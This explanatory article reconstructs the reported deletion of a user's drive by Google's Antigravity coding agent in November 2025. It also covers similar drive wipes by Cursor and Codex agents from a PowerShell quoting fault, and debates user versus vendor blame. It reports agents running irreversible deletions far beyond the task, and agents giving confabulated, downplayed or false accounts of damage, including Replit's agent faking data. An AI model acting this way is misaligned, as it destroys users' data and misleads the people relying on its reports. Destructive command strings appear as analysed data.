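# The deletion of a user's D: drive by Google's Antigravity coding agent, November 2025

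## What happened to the drive

On 27 November 2025, a photographer in Greece found the D: drive of his Windows computer empty. He had been building a small photo-sorting program with Google Antigravity, a programming environment released nine days earlier. He said its AI agent had erased the drive while clearing a temporary folder, and he published messages the agent generated afterwards that contain the same explanation.

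### Antigravity and its terminal settings

Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025 as part of the launch of Gemini 3, its newest AI model (Smith, 2025, *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained*). Antigravity is an integrated development environment (IDE), a program that combines a code editor, tools for running code and a terminal in one window. In *Google Antigravity*, published the same day, the programmer Willison (2025) described it as a desktop application built on VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and at first glance much like Cursor, an earlier AI editor. Google offered it free to individuals as a public preview for Windows, macOS and Linux (Google, 2025).

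An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking the actions itself, while a chat assistant writes code or commands for a person to run. In Google's example, the agent writes the code for a new feature, launches the application from the terminal, and tests the feature in a browser, all without anyone stepping in. Google expected people to check this work through what it called Artifacts, such as task lists, plans and screenshots, because it thought scrolling through the raw record of the agent's actions was tedious.

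The terminal is a window for typed commands, which can copy, move or delete any file the user's account can access. Unless something restricts the agent, Windows runs its commands as if the user had typed them.

A setting named Terminal Command Auto Execution controlled whether the agent had to ask the user before running a command. Google's documentation page *Agent Modes / Settings* lists three values. Under Off, the agent needed approval for any command that wasn't on an allow list. Under Auto, the agent decided whether to ask before each command. Under Turbo, it ran every command without asking, except those on a deny list. The user could edit both lists.

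Antigravity recommended a more cautious setting than Turbo to new users. A setup guide from the programming school Coding Blocks describes four presets offered at first launch. The recommended one, "Agent-assisted development", let the agent run most commands by itself but stop for approval when it judged that necessary, which matches Auto. Another, "Agent-driven development", ran terminal commands automatically and checked in with the user as little as possible. According to the guide, users could change any of these choices later, even while the agent was working.

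Another setting controlled whether the agent could view and edit files outside the workspace, the project folder open at the time. By default, it could view and edit only files in the workspace and in a folder of Antigravity's own data. But according to every account of what happened on 27 November, a terminal command reached files far outside the project.

### The session

The press called the user Tassos M, and his Reddit username was u/Deep-Hyena492. PiunikaWeb (2025), drawing on reporting by the technology site The Register, describes him as a photographer and graphic designer. He wanted a program that would let him rate photos and then sort them into folders automatically, according to How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025). Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* describes him as a casual developer trying out Antigravity. Verma's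 *Google’s Antigravity AI wiped a full drive* (2025) reported that his agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro. He had set it to Turbo.

At some point the unfinished application's server needed to be restarted. A web application in development runs on a small server program on the developer's own machine. That program keeps a cache, a folder of ready-made files that lets it start faster. An outdated cache can make the application keep running old code, so developers routinely clear it. Nothing is lost, because the server rebuilds the folder.

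Reports disagree about who proposed clearing the cache. According to Windows Central, TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* and Fudzilla's *Google’s agentic AI torches user’s drive* (2025), the user asked the agent to do it. Landymore, citing the user's video in *Google’s AI Deletes User’s Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology*, writes that Tassos wanted the server restarted and the agent replied that the cache had to be cleared first. Windows Central and Fudzilla both took the story from the hardware site Tom's Hardware, so their accounts are not independent. The two versions could also both be true, because Tassos may well have told the agent to go ahead after it named the step. In none of these reports did he ask the agent to delete anything beyond the cache.

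In Turbo mode, the agent ran its command without asking for approval. Tassos then noticed that far more than the cache was gone. He asked the agent whether he had ever given it "permission to delete all the files in my D drive". Its reply, as Landymore quotes it, began, "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that." The agent then referred to "the logs from a previous step" and said that the command to clear the project cache "appears to have incorrectly targeted the root of your ...", meaning the top folder, which contains everything else on the drive. It also apologized, using the phrase "a critical failure on my part", which several outlets put in their headlines or opening lines.

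When Tassos wrote back that he had lost everything, the agent produced a second, longer apology. TechRadar reports that the agent also suggested data recovery software and "possibly hiring a professional".

The public learned all of this from Tassos himself, through screenshots of the conversation and an 11-minute video he made afterward to document the damage. Notebookcheck's *Google AI deletes entire partition* reports that he posted the video after people began accusing him of spreading fake news. In the video's title, he blames Turbo mode, and a viewer who commented in the forum thread *computer, please do something* also wrote that Tassos had Antigravity set to Turbo. The viewer noticed that Antigravity hid the model's reasoning and outputs, and thought this made troubleshooting impossible.

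The video and screenshots are good evidence that the drive was empty and of how the agent worded its explanation, but they are much weaker evidence of the deletion itself. A Hacker News commenter, jeroenhd, looked for the step that had produced the command and found only the model's recap of it. Without a transcript of the deletion, jeroenhd wrote, "we'll probably never know for sure" which step was to blame.

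### The command

Most reports that name the command give it as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. By itself, `rmdir` (short for "remove directory") deletes only an empty folder. According to Microsoft's reference page, `/s` extends the deletion to every subfolder and file inside, and `/q`, for "quiet", turns off the confirmation prompt that Windows would otherwise show before deleting the whole tree. The target, `d:\`, is the root of the D: drive.

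That command empties the drive, so running it would fully explain the deletion. But it is less certain that the agent ran it than the repeated press reports suggest. How-To Geek traces the command to logs that "the AI itself reviewed", meaning the agent's account after the fact. Verma and Notebookcheck state as fact that the agent ran it, but neither reproduces a terminal record from the moment of the deletion.

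The wording also varies. Notebookcheck prints the command without its final backslash. Commenters in the Hacker News thread quoted a much longer one:

`rmdir /s /q D:\ETSY 2025\Antigravity Projects\Image Selector\client\node_modules.vite`

This version targets a folder deep in the project, apparently the cache of Vite, a common development server for web applications, while the short version targets the entire drive. Either the agent ran both commands, or one of them is a later reconstruction. The main technical dispute about the case is how a command to delete the folder could have led to the loss of the drive, but the agent's messages and the user's account agree that the command was meant for the cache and that the deletion extended to the whole drive.

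Much of the coverage gets `/q` wrong. How-To Geek and the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua wrote that the switch also makes the deletion bypass the Recycle Bin, the folder where Windows keeps deleted files until the user empties it. TechRadar listed "no file recovery" among the switch's effects. Under Microsoft's definition, `/q` only suppresses the confirmation, and it works only together with `/s`.

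The deleted files bypassed the Recycle Bin because, as Verma correctly said, they were deleted through the terminal. The Recycle Bin is mainly a feature of File Explorer, the program people use to browse their folders, and Ask Leo!'s *Why Aren't Deleted Files Always Moved into the Recycle Bin?* explains that the Windows Command Prompt does not use it. A Microsoft support page recommends deleting from the command prompt with a related command, DEL, to people who want to skip the Recycle Bin.

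If the agent had left out `/q`, Windows would have asked for confirmation once and, if the answer was yes, deleted the files just as permanently. The prompt would have appeared in the terminal, where the agent was issuing the commands.

### What was lost

Files that skip the Recycle Bin can sometimes be recovered, because Windows marks their disk space as free and the old data can stay there until something new overwrites it. Tassos tried Recuva, one of the best-known programs for recovering such data, and How-To Geek reports that it failed on most of his lost media files. Verma describes a worse result, in which Recuva brought back files but none of the images, videos or documents would open.

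Verma also reports that after the deletion the agent tried to recover the project files on its own, and that this probably overwrote some of the data that Recuva might otherwise have found. That further loss would have been avoidable, since the usual advice after an accidental deletion is to write nothing more to the drive. Notebookcheck reports that only the current project folder survived. The agent could have rebuilt it while trying to recover the files, or Windows could have blocked the deletion of files that a running program still held open. Neither explanation is confirmed, and TechRadar counts the project's code among the losses.

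Tassos lost all or nearly all of the data on the drive, but he had copies of most of his work on another drive, PiunikaWeb reported on 2 December. Several articles nevertheless repeated, without qualification, his statement to the agent that he had "lost everything". The excerpt of the story that dev.ua ran says that no backup of the projects existed. The two reports could both be right if dev.ua meant only his programming projects. If they do conflict, PiunikaWeb's is more likely to be correct, because it draws on a news site that had been in touch with Tassos. The permanent loss was therefore whatever he had stored only on D:, and the reports don't give the amount.

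### How the story spread

Tassos posted his account in a Reddit forum about Antigravity. It spread from there to X and Hacker News, where the thread received 544 points, a high score for that site. Some Hacker News readers doubted the story, including one who said that dramatic stories on Reddit should generally be treated with skepticism. Others argued about the settings, or about whether a program's apology means anything.

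The technology press covered the incident in the first days of December, and Google told The Register that it was investigating. PiunikaWeb and Landymore both compared the case to one from the previous summer, in which a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a business's database and then generated a similar show of remorse. Windows Central, Landymore and Fudzilla all credit Tom's Hardware, and nearly all the coverage relies on the same post, screenshots and video, so the number of articles is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

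Two public registers of harm from AI systems also recorded the case. One, the AI Incident Database, lists it as Incident 1433, under the title *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026). Its editors date the event to 27 November 2025 but created the record on 28 March 2026, and they attach two press articles, from The Register and How-To Geek. The title includes the word "reportedly", and the editors list Google's role as alleged. An automatic classifier filed the incident under "Lack of capability or robustness" and labelled the cause as an AI system and the harm as unintentional.

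The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the other register, a monitor that collects news reports automatically. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) is dated 30 November. It classifies the event as an "incident" rather than a "hazard", because the harm had already occurred, and lists the harm as economic or property damage. An AI model wrote the summary, and two of its details go beyond the evidence. It calls the original task a "folder deletion request", which is accurate only if the user proposed clearing the cache. It also says the agent was "bypassing safeguards", although Tassos had chosen the setting that let the agent proceed without asking.

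## Who was held responsible

Critics of Tassos mainly faulted him for choosing Turbo mode, and many readers on Reddit and Hacker News thought this alone made him responsible. Others blamed Google for offering the setting and advertising the product to amateurs. Tassos blamed both himself and Google. A few readers doubted that the agent had deleted anything.

### The case against the user

In the Hacker News thread, the commenter sunaookami had "absolutely no sympathy" for anyone running Antigravity in Turbo mode, because it was not the default and users could read in its description that commands would run automatically. GaryBluto compared Tassos to a driver who doesn't wear a seatbelt and then blames the carmaker. GaryBluto disliked Google, but would hold it responsible only if its software could delete a drive without the user explicitly allowing it to.

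The settings support much of this. Google's documentation describes Turbo as "Always auto-execute terminal commands". Setup also offered a more cautious option, which IshKebab, another commenter in the thread, recalled as something like "Auto (recommended)", with an assurance that Antigravity would not run dangerous commands. NitpickLawyer recalled that the middle option ran most commands but asked before deletions. The documentation contains no such assurance and states only that under Auto the agent decides whether to ask. Still, Tassos had not chosen the option that Google recommended. He could also have put `rmdir` on the deny list, and if the agent did run that command, his list did not block it.

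Some critics blamed Tassos's inexperience. He had apparently struggled with the standard command for starting his application, and one commenter, jeroenhd, thought a catastrophe was inevitable given how little Tassos knew about the command line. Another commenter, lupire, replied that tens of thousands of novices had failed at the same step without erasing a hard drive.

The setting's name is part of Tassos's defence. "Turbo" suggests speed, but polotics pointed out in the same thread that the model doesn't run any faster. The equivalent option is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` in OpenAI's Codex and `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in Anthropic's Claude Code. The commenter who listed them, fragmede, was blaming Tassos, but the comparison helps him, because both names include "dangerously" while "Turbo" sounds like an improvement. Rikudou replied that Codex also has a shortcut,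 `--yolo`, but even that name, short for "you only live once", hints at a risk.

According to eviks, a clear description would have told users in big red letters that the agent could delete the whole drive without confirmation. sunaookami replied that users had already been warned that the agent could run any terminal command without permission. They disagreed about how much a user should have to infer. A programmer knows that "any command" includes one that erases a disk. Tassos, interviewed for The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), said he was not a developer and knew only a bit of HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages of web pages. He could have understood every word of the description and still not have seen the danger. The deny list requires the same knowledge, since users must know a dangerous command by name to list it.

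Windows Central reports that Tassos also told his critics that nothing during setup had suggested a backup or a container, an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files the user has shared with it. According to How-To Geek, he added that Antigravity had never asked him for access to the whole drive. In a comment about Turbo quoted by PiunikaWeb, he wrote that if there was any chance of such a mistake, "the only option should be OFF". That would have taken automatic execution away from everyone, including programmers who understood the risk and wanted it anyway.

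The same argument recurred in July 2026, after another Windows user reported in *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, that Antigravity had erased the C: drive. One person replied, "It is your fault", and another wrote that whoever grants an agent unrestricted access bears full responsibility. The user answered that if people must check every line of the agent's commands, the tool "completely defeats its own purpose". This is a good objection to blaming users in general, because Google promotes Antigravity as a way to hand over whole tasks. It is weaker in Tassos's case, since he could have handed over most of the work under Auto.

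According to a guide on the independent site Agentpedia, Google later renamed the automatic option "Always Proceed" and labels it "high autonomy, high risk". The name "Turbo" had included no such warning. Google's tutorial *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* tells new users to choose "Review-driven development" at setup, whereas the preset recommended at launch let the agent run most commands by itself. Neither page mentions Tassos, so the changes may have had other causes.

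### The case against Google

Google advertised Antigravity as "built for user trust", a line that both Windows Central and Landymore quote. Google named "a hobbyist vibe-coding in their spare time" among the intended users. Vibe coding means making software by telling an AI what you want and reading little or none of the code, which fairly describes what Tassos was doing. He told The Register that he had used the product as Google advertised it.

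Google also aimed its launch material at a wide audience. In an announcement that TechSpot reproduces in part, it wrote that it wanted to "enable anyone with an idea to experience liftoff". VentureBeat reported that trust was one of the product's four tenets, along with autonomy, feedback and self-improvement. Google was more careful in its post for developers, where it wrote that "Delegating work to an agent requires trust" and relied on Artifacts to earn that trust. Artifacts can help a user judge whether a new feature works, but they are not a check on each terminal command.

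Google invited hobbyists to use Antigravity, but let the agent run a command that almost nobody clearing a cache would want. How-To Geek called the biggest problem "the combination of an aggressive command and zero guardrails". The Linux deletion command `rm` already had a similar guardrail, built to stop people from erasing the root of the file system by mistake. According to a commenter in the Hacker News thread, its developers added the protection in 2003 and made it the default in 2006.

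Several commenters argued that the seatbelt comparison supported the opposite conclusion. heisenbit pointed out that the law requires drivers to train before they take a car on the road, and that society has spent decades teaching people about cars, whereas AI agents are new. low_tech_love wrote that Google was using its customers as "free crash dummies". Dilettante_ replied that anyone who volunteers to fly a dangerous prototype has to rely on their own skill. That would be a fair answer if Google had presented Antigravity as a dangerous prototype. Google called the release a public preview, but it also told hobbyists that they could trust it.

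Google's additional terms for Antigravity make users "solely responsible" for "the actions and tasks performed by an AI Agent", according to a third-party copy of the terms and a quotation posted on Hacker News by a commenter called criddell. Users are also responsible for deciding whether an agent is fit for its use, authorizing its access to data and systems, and supervising it in production environments (live systems that people depend on). Anyone who downloads or uses Antigravity accepts these terms. Read literally, they make Tassos responsible for the whole loss.

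The clause is standard for Google's agents. Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* makes customers "solely responsible" for supervising their agents and "for all actions they perform", and Google kept the Antigravity clause in a later version of the terms. When criddell quoted the Antigravity clause, eviks asked what "this bunch of legalese" had to do with the matter. The clause bears on who pays, but not on whether Google designed the product well, since a company can attach the same disclaimer to any design, however careless. The terms also left a hobbyist to judge whether the agent was suitable for him, although Google's marketing had told him that it was.

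The Antigravity terms incorporate Google's general terms, under which users in the European Economic Area, including Greece, contract with Google Ireland. European consumer law can make unfair terms in such contracts unenforceable, which could include this clause. None of the press reports mentions a legal claim by Tassos, so the clause's effect on his case remains theoretical.

### Shared responsibility

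Tassos wrote on Reddit that responsibility is shared if a tool can issue a catastrophic and irreversible command. He blamed the user "for trusting it" and "the creator for designing a system with zero ...", the latter quoted by The Register. He was harder on himself in the description of his video: "Trusting the AI blindly was my mistake."

The user told The Register that he didn't mean to criticize Google directly and wanted other people to be more careful. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google's Agentic AI wipes user's entire HDD without permission in catastrophic failure*, he warned others against using Turbo mode, at least in the beginning, and said that he still loved Google and used all its products. But he hadn't expected such an error from a company with so many engineers and so much money. He said in the video that he didn't think he would use Antigravity again.

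The user blamed both Antigravity and himself, and both judgments are open to challenge. His claim that the product had "zero guardrails" is too strong, because it had two more cautious settings and a deny list. These were all optional, though, and once he had chosen Turbo without adding `rmdir` to the deny list, the agent could run the command without any check. He blamed himself for trusting the product, but Google had asked users to trust it.

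Even so, the user's view that both he and Google were at fault fits the known facts better than blaming only one of them. He gave up the chance to approve commands, and only Google could have made the agent require approval before erasing a drive. How to divide the blame depends largely on how well the user understands the risk. A professional programmer who turns on Turbo knows what a terminal can do and knowingly accepts most of the risk. Google bears more of the responsibility when the user is a photographer it has encouraged to try vibe coding, because he lacks that knowledge.

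### Doubts about the report

Some readers thought the argument over blame was premature. One commenter on the Tom's Hardware article had watched the video and was "very skeptical this happened via AI", and another called the story "probably fake". On Hacker News, one commenter dismissed the Reddit post as engagement bait and noted how readily its author agreed with the replies. In the thread, viraptor found it suspicious that someone whose drive had just been deleted would calmly question the agent.

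Synarchefriend raised a stronger doubt, saying they thought the model was taking the user's claim "at face value" and asking where the actual command was. Tassos's question about permission assumed that the agent had deleted the files. Language models often go along with a false assumption in a question, so the agent might have produced the same confession if something else had emptied the drive.

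The video and the interview weigh against these doubts. Tassos made the video partly to show that he was not, in the words of Windows Central, "a Google competitor stirring up mud". A Hacker News reader who urged the doubters to watch it thought everything in it was consistent with this having really happened to a learner. Tassos also answered questions from The Register, but asked to be identified only as Tassos M because he didn't want to be permanently linked to something that could "become a controversy or conspiracy against Google". People looking for attention seldom ask for that, although a partial name also makes his account harder to check. The Register found posts from several other Antigravity users who said the agent had deleted parts of their projects without permission.

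All this makes a hoax unlikely, but the command is still missing, and synarchefriend's question is reasonable even if Tassos was honest, because he could have been mistaken about what emptied the drive.

### Google's response and the press verdicts

Google was better placed than anyone to establish whether its agent had deleted the drive. Under the Antigravity terms, Google records and stores data about how people use the product, so it may have held a record of the session. A spokesperson told The Register that the company took such issues seriously, and added, "We're aware of this report and we're actively investigating what this developer encountered." Google thus acknowledged the report without saying whether the agent had deleted the drive, though The Register described it as acknowledging "the problem". Google did not comment to The Register on vibe coding tools in general.

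The AI Incident Database entry, created four months later, mentions the investigation but gives no result. Its editors worked from two early press articles, so the omission is weak evidence that Google never published a result.

The Register described the case as part of what it called a troubling trend, and it also compared it to Replit's deletion of a customer's database in July 2025. Replit's agent had also produced fake data and covered up bugs. Replit told the customer that the database could not be restored, but he restored it with a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state. Tassos could not do the same for the files he hadn't copied elsewhere. The Replit case is a reason to treat the Antigravity agent's messages to Tassos with caution, because it shows that a coding platform can confidently give a false account of damage it has caused.

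The Register's conclusion was "caveat coder", a play on the Latin for "buyer beware". It advised people to at least run such tools in locked-down environments, well away from anything like a production system. How-To Geek also recommended isolating Antigravity from critical data, but its writer thought a tool that could delete an entire drive without asking was "not the tool for hobbyists". The writer thought Tassos should never have given the AI so much control, but found it "hard to fault him" when Google marketed the product to non-developers. Isolation takes some technical skill to set up, so the less experienced users who most need The Register's advice will find it harder to follow.

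TechRadar called for a conversation about "better defaults" and described Turbo as a mode for power users who are confident that the AI knows what it is doing. A better default setting would not have helped Tassos, who had already switched away from the recommended one. The criticism applies to him only if "better defaults" means requiring a person's approval for some commands in every mode, including Turbo.

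## Why the command reached the root of the drive

Nobody has published the deletion command as the terminal received it, so every explanation of how it reached the root of D: starts from what the agent wrote afterwards. The most popular explanation, a space in a folder name, fails a simple test. A more convincing explanation appeared in 2026, when users of other coding agents lost whole drives during small cleanups and some still had the commands.

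### The agent's account of itself

A language model explains an earlier command the way it writes any other text, by producing words that fit the conversation so far. It has no separate memory of why it issued the command. If the command and its output are still in the conversation, the model can reread them, and its explanation may well be correct. If they are missing or ambiguous, it will often produce a plausible explanation anyway, and a reader can't tell from the wording that it has done so.

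The agent told Tassos that its command "appears to have" targeted the root, which sounds like an inference. A commenter copied a line of the agent's visible reasoning into the Hacker News thread: "I also need to reproduce the command locally, with different paths". This suggests the agent was still working out what the command had done while it prepared its reply.

Tassos's leading question made a confession even more likely. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and someone who has just lost a drive will probably prefer a full apology to "I can't tell".

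The visible reasoning is no better as evidence, because it was only a summary. According to orbital-decay, another commenter in the thread, a small separate model writes these summaries, and they are useless for finding the cause of an error. When asked for proof, orbital-decay cited only personal observation of Gemini's hidden reasoning, so the claim about the small model is unconfirmed. But even an accurate summary would leave out the exact characters of the command, and one character could have determined whether it targeted a folder or the whole drive.

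### An unquoted space

The project was in a folder called "ETSY 2025". Someone on Reddit guessed that the agent had left out the quotation marks around the path and that Windows had cut the path off at a space, leaving only `D:\`. A commenter called ggm repeated the idea on Hacker News, where Dylan16807 asked people not to repeat "some guy's guess about spaces as fact". People still repeated it, and *Google Antigravity Data Loss Alert*, a blog post by the software company remio, presented it as the root cause and advised readers to remove spaces from their folder names.

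The Windows Command Prompt does split an unquoted path at its spaces. Because `rmdir` accepts several folders at once, the long command that circulated on Hacker News, `rmdir /s /q D:\ETSY 2025\Antigravity Projects\Image Selector\client\node_modules.vite`, has four targets:

1. `D:\ETSY`
2. `2025\Antigravity`
3. `Projects\Image`
4. `Selector\client\node_modules.vite`

`D:\ETSY` is a complete path. The other three have no drive letter, so Windows looks for them inside the terminal's current folder. None of the four is the root of the drive.

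A commenter called letmevoteplease tested this by running the same command on a Z: drive without `/q`. Windows tried to delete `Z:\ETSY` and reported that it could not find the other three parts of the path. It did not delete the drive. Leaving out `/q` only brings back the confirmation prompt, so it does not change what the command targets. At worst, missing quotation marks would have made Windows delete a folder called "ETSY", if Tassos had one.

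remio partly acknowledges the problem in its blog post. Its example gives the first target as `D:\AI`, but the post adds that "in certain contexts" Windows may treat this as simply `D:\`. It doesn't name a context, and the Z: test contradicts the claim.

The test rules out the explanation as people stated it, but it can't establish what the agent ran, because the long command is probably not an exact copy. Vite keeps its cache in a folder called `.vite` inside `node_modules`, so the path should end in `node_modules\.vite`, but the backslash is missing. Forum software often drops a backslash before a punctuation mark, which would explain the error, but other characters may be missing too.

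### A stray space, or a series of retries

A misplaced extra space would have been far more dangerous than missing quotation marks. Language models write in tokens, which are short chunks of text, and many tokens include the space before a word. In the Hacker News thread, atq2119 suggested that the model might have picked a token with a leading space instead of one without. The command would then have begun `rmdir /s /q D:\ ETSY 2025\`, and Windows would have taken `D:\` as the first folder to delete. atq2119 had seen GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, insert a similar unwanted space into code.

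A reader called deltoidmaximus had assumed instead that the folder's name started with a space, but then tried to create such a folder and found that File Explorer in Windows 11 silently removes the space. Tassos would have had to create the folder from the command line, which is unlikely given how little he knew about it. The remaining explanation is that the model added the space by mistake, in which case the saved text of the command would show a gap after `D:\`.

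The commenter joeframbach thought the agent had worked its way up the folder tree. After failing to delete the cache folder, it would have tried each parent folder in turn until it reached `rmdir D:\`. This would explain the two versions of the command in circulation, since the long one would be the first attempt and the short one the last. Confirming this would require a terminal record with several deletion commands in a row, each with a shorter path than the one before, and an error after all but the last. The agent's messages mention only one command. In several later cases, agents did retry failed deletions, but they kept the same target and changed the method.

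### A quoting fault between two shells

In February 2026, a Reddit user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the GPT-5.3 Codex model, for a script to remove the cache folders that Python creates. The script emptied the F: drive. Gizmochina reported that the losses included project files and data from Docker, a program for running software in containers, and that the user recovered some of it from backups. This time the user's post included an analysis of the command, and the cause was the way Windows handles quotation marks.

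A shell is a program that interprets typed commands, and Windows comes with two, the old Command Prompt (`cmd`) and the newer PowerShell. In PowerShell, `rmdir` runs a different command that doesn't accept `/s` and `/q`. An agent in PowerShell can still use the old `rmdir` by passing it to the Command Prompt in the form `cmd /c "..."`. But the folder's path often needs quotation marks too, which puts one pair inside another.

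Agents tend to put a backslash before each of the inner pair of quotation marks, as in `\"`. In many programming languages, and in the usual Linux shells, the backslash makes the quotation mark part of the text instead of the end of it. PowerShell uses the backtick for this purpose, as Herter (2026) explains in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*. It treats the backslash as an ordinary character.

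The best-recorded example comes from Cursor. On 15 June 2026, a user asked its agent to move a project folder from the Desktop to the D: drive. The move succeeded, and the agent then decided to delete the empty folder left behind. The user later recovered the command from Cursor's stored data and published it in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. With the path shortened, it was:

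`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\Users\...\Desktop\folder\""`

PowerShell's quoting rules lead from this command to the root of the drive in four steps.

1. PowerShell starts a piece of text at the first quotation mark.
2. It sees nothing special in the backslash before `c:`, so the quotation mark after that backslash ends the text. The piece now consists of `rmdir /s /q \`.
3. PowerShell passes this piece to the Command Prompt, followed by the path to the folder as a separate piece.
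4. The Command Prompt runs `rmdir` with a lone backslash as its first target.

According to Microsoft's reference page *Rmdir (rd)*, a path that starts with a backslash begins at the root directory. A backslash with nothing after it therefore refers to the root of whichever drive the terminal is using.

The output that Cursor had stored supports this. It was about 95 kilobytes of "access denied" messages, mostly for protected files that Windows refused to delete. The lines the user published are for files in the folder for installed programs. Deleting one empty folder can't produce such a list. The paths also start with a backslash and have no drive letter, as one would expect if the target was `\` and not `C:\`. The user lost about 200 GB and had to reinstall Windows.

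Published explanations of the fault differ in detail. Gizmochina writes that the path shrank to a single backslash. Itdaily's *ChatGPT Codex erases hard drive after minor typo* reports that the deletion ran both in the intended folder and elsewhere, which better fits a command with two targets. The Cursor user blamed the Command Prompt for removing the outer quotation marks and damaging the path.

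Another Cursor user, Aleksey_Nm (2026), in *[Windows] Agent Shell*, lost most of a D: drive to the same form of command on 28 July 2026. The agent was deleting a temporary folder, and Windows logged about 210,000 deleted files in 40 seconds. Aleksey_Nm thought the error came from a backslash at the end of the path, combined with the terminal being inside the folder it was deleting.

The folder the terminal was in can't be essential to the failure. In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, the agent was trying to delete a folder called "US" and gave only its name, so the terminal must have been in the folder above, yet the log still listed files from the root of the drive. The path in Aleksey_Nm's command also didn't end in a backslash of its own, since the last one was there to escape the quotation mark. A Cursor employee told Aleksey_Nm that this reading of the cause was right, but then described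 only the general problem, that the quoting "can collapse so the delete resolves to the drive root".

### How often it happened

Cursor users reported the same failure on personal computers and on at least one company server. On 13 May 2026, a user typed "sync" to update a code repository. The agent hit a permissions problem and tried to delete a folder with `rd`, the short name for `rmdir`, inside the same double set of quotation marks. According to *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, this removed about 250 GB from the server's C: drive and destroyed the websites it hosted.

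In several cases, the agent used `cmd /c` only after a gentler method had failed. *Agent wiped D* describes a loss of about 80 GB after the agent failed to delete a program that was still running, then tried again with `rmdir /s /q`. In *Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor*, the F: drive disappeared after the last of four commands. The earlier attempts probably failed because the folder names contained square brackets, which PowerShell treats as a search pattern. The user suspected PowerShell's own deletion command, but the fourth command has the same nested quotation marks as the others. That user's copy of Cursor dated from 21 October 2025, so agents were probably already writing this kind of command when Tassos lost his drive.

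A Cursor employee confirmed the fault in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, explaining that certain quoting between PowerShell and `cmd` can reduce the path to the root of the drive. Another employee, replying to the user who lost 80 GB, called it a bug the company was tracking and said the user had done nothing wrong. Neither employee could say when Cursor would fix it.

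A user of OpenAI's Codex reported in *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* that the command `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""` had emptied the whole project folder. The user thought the command had targeted the project folder, not the root of the drive. But it timed out after about 14 seconds, so it could also have started at the root and never finished. OpenAI staff passed the report on for investigation.

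In March 2026, other users described much larger losses in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, including one of about 370 GB and one of 700 GB. OpenAI replied that it was aware of the problem and was working to improve Codex on Windows. None of these users posted the command, so a different fault may have caused some or all of the losses.

### The Antigravity deletion of July 2026

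On 21 July 2026, Antigravity erased most of a user's C: drive. After a download error, the user had told the agent to stop, delete the working folders from that session and start again. The user posted a message in *CRITICAL BUG* in which the agent said that it had reviewed its internal log and that the command was `rmdir /s /q \`. The user recovered most of the files from cloud storage but had to reinstall Windows.

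That command is identical to the text that PowerShell cuts off in the second step of the Cursor example. It would be an odd detail to invent, because few people would think of using a lone backslash to delete a drive. But the command, like the explanation Tassos received, comes from the agent's own account, and the model could have picked up the idea from articles about the fault, which had been online since February.

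The Cursor cases show how reliable such accounts are, because users could compare them with stored output. After the deletion of 15 June, the agent noted in its reasoning that a quoting problem had made `rmdir` delete the root of C:, and the stored command and output support this. On 28 July, the agent treated the result as a failed cleanup, although the error messages listed folders at the root of the drive. On the company server, the agent saw that website folders were disappearing, but downplayed this and carried on. An agent that has the output to read can therefore describe its error correctly, but does not always do so.

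Google hasn't confirmed a quoting fault in Antigravity, and no one in the July thread replied as a Google employee. In *Antigravity Delete My C*, another user, David_Alves, reported losing a C: drive for the second time but didn't post a command either. A representative apologized and said that internal teams would investigate.

### Whether the fault explains November 2025

Much of what is known about Tassos's computer fits the quoting fault. Antigravity is built on VS Code, which opens PowerShell by default on Windows, and the project was on D:, so a lone backslash would have meant the root of D:. The path also contained spaces, which gave the agent a good reason to put quotation marks around it. If the quoting fault was the cause, the agent added quotation marks in a form that PowerShell misread, rather than omitting them as the Reddit guess suggested.

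The two published versions of the command don't fit this explanation so well. Neither contains `cmd /c` or any quotation marks, and the AI Incident Database, like most of the press, gives the target as `d:\` rather than a lone backslash. These differences would matter a great deal in a terminal record, but they matter less here because both versions seem to come from the agent's retelling, and the agent could easily have replaced `\` with the drive it stood for.

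The quoting fault is therefore a serious candidate, and the only one known to have emptied other drives, but nobody has shown that it emptied this one. If the original command contained `\"` inside `cmd /c`, that would confirm the quoting fault. Without the command, the error messages might be enough. Paths that began with a bare backslash would point to the quoting fault, and paths that began with `D:\` would point to a stray space or a series of retries.

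## Which safeguards would have stopped it

Nobody has established whether the agent ran a plain `rmdir /s /q d:\` or a longer command that PowerShell parsed incorrectly, and some safeguards would have stopped one but not the other. A sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit which files a program can change, would have protected the photos in both cases. Antigravity had no sandbox for Windows in November 2025.

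### Human approval

If Tassos had chosen the Off setting, Antigravity would have shown him the command and waited for his answer. The plain version of the command is short and visibly targets a drive with no folder after it. Tassos knew little about the command line, but he could have asked what `d:\` meant before approving the command.

The misquoted version of the command would have been much harder to catch. Tassos would have seen `rmdir` followed by the full path of the cache folder he wanted to delete. The only sign of the error would have been a backslash before each inner quotation mark, which programmers often see in correct commands.

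People also approve permission prompts so often that they stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

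Anthropic ran a more informative test. Hyrax reports that the testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since even fresh testers let through about five in six. Anthropic used its research to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so the result would be more convincing if someone else repeated the test.

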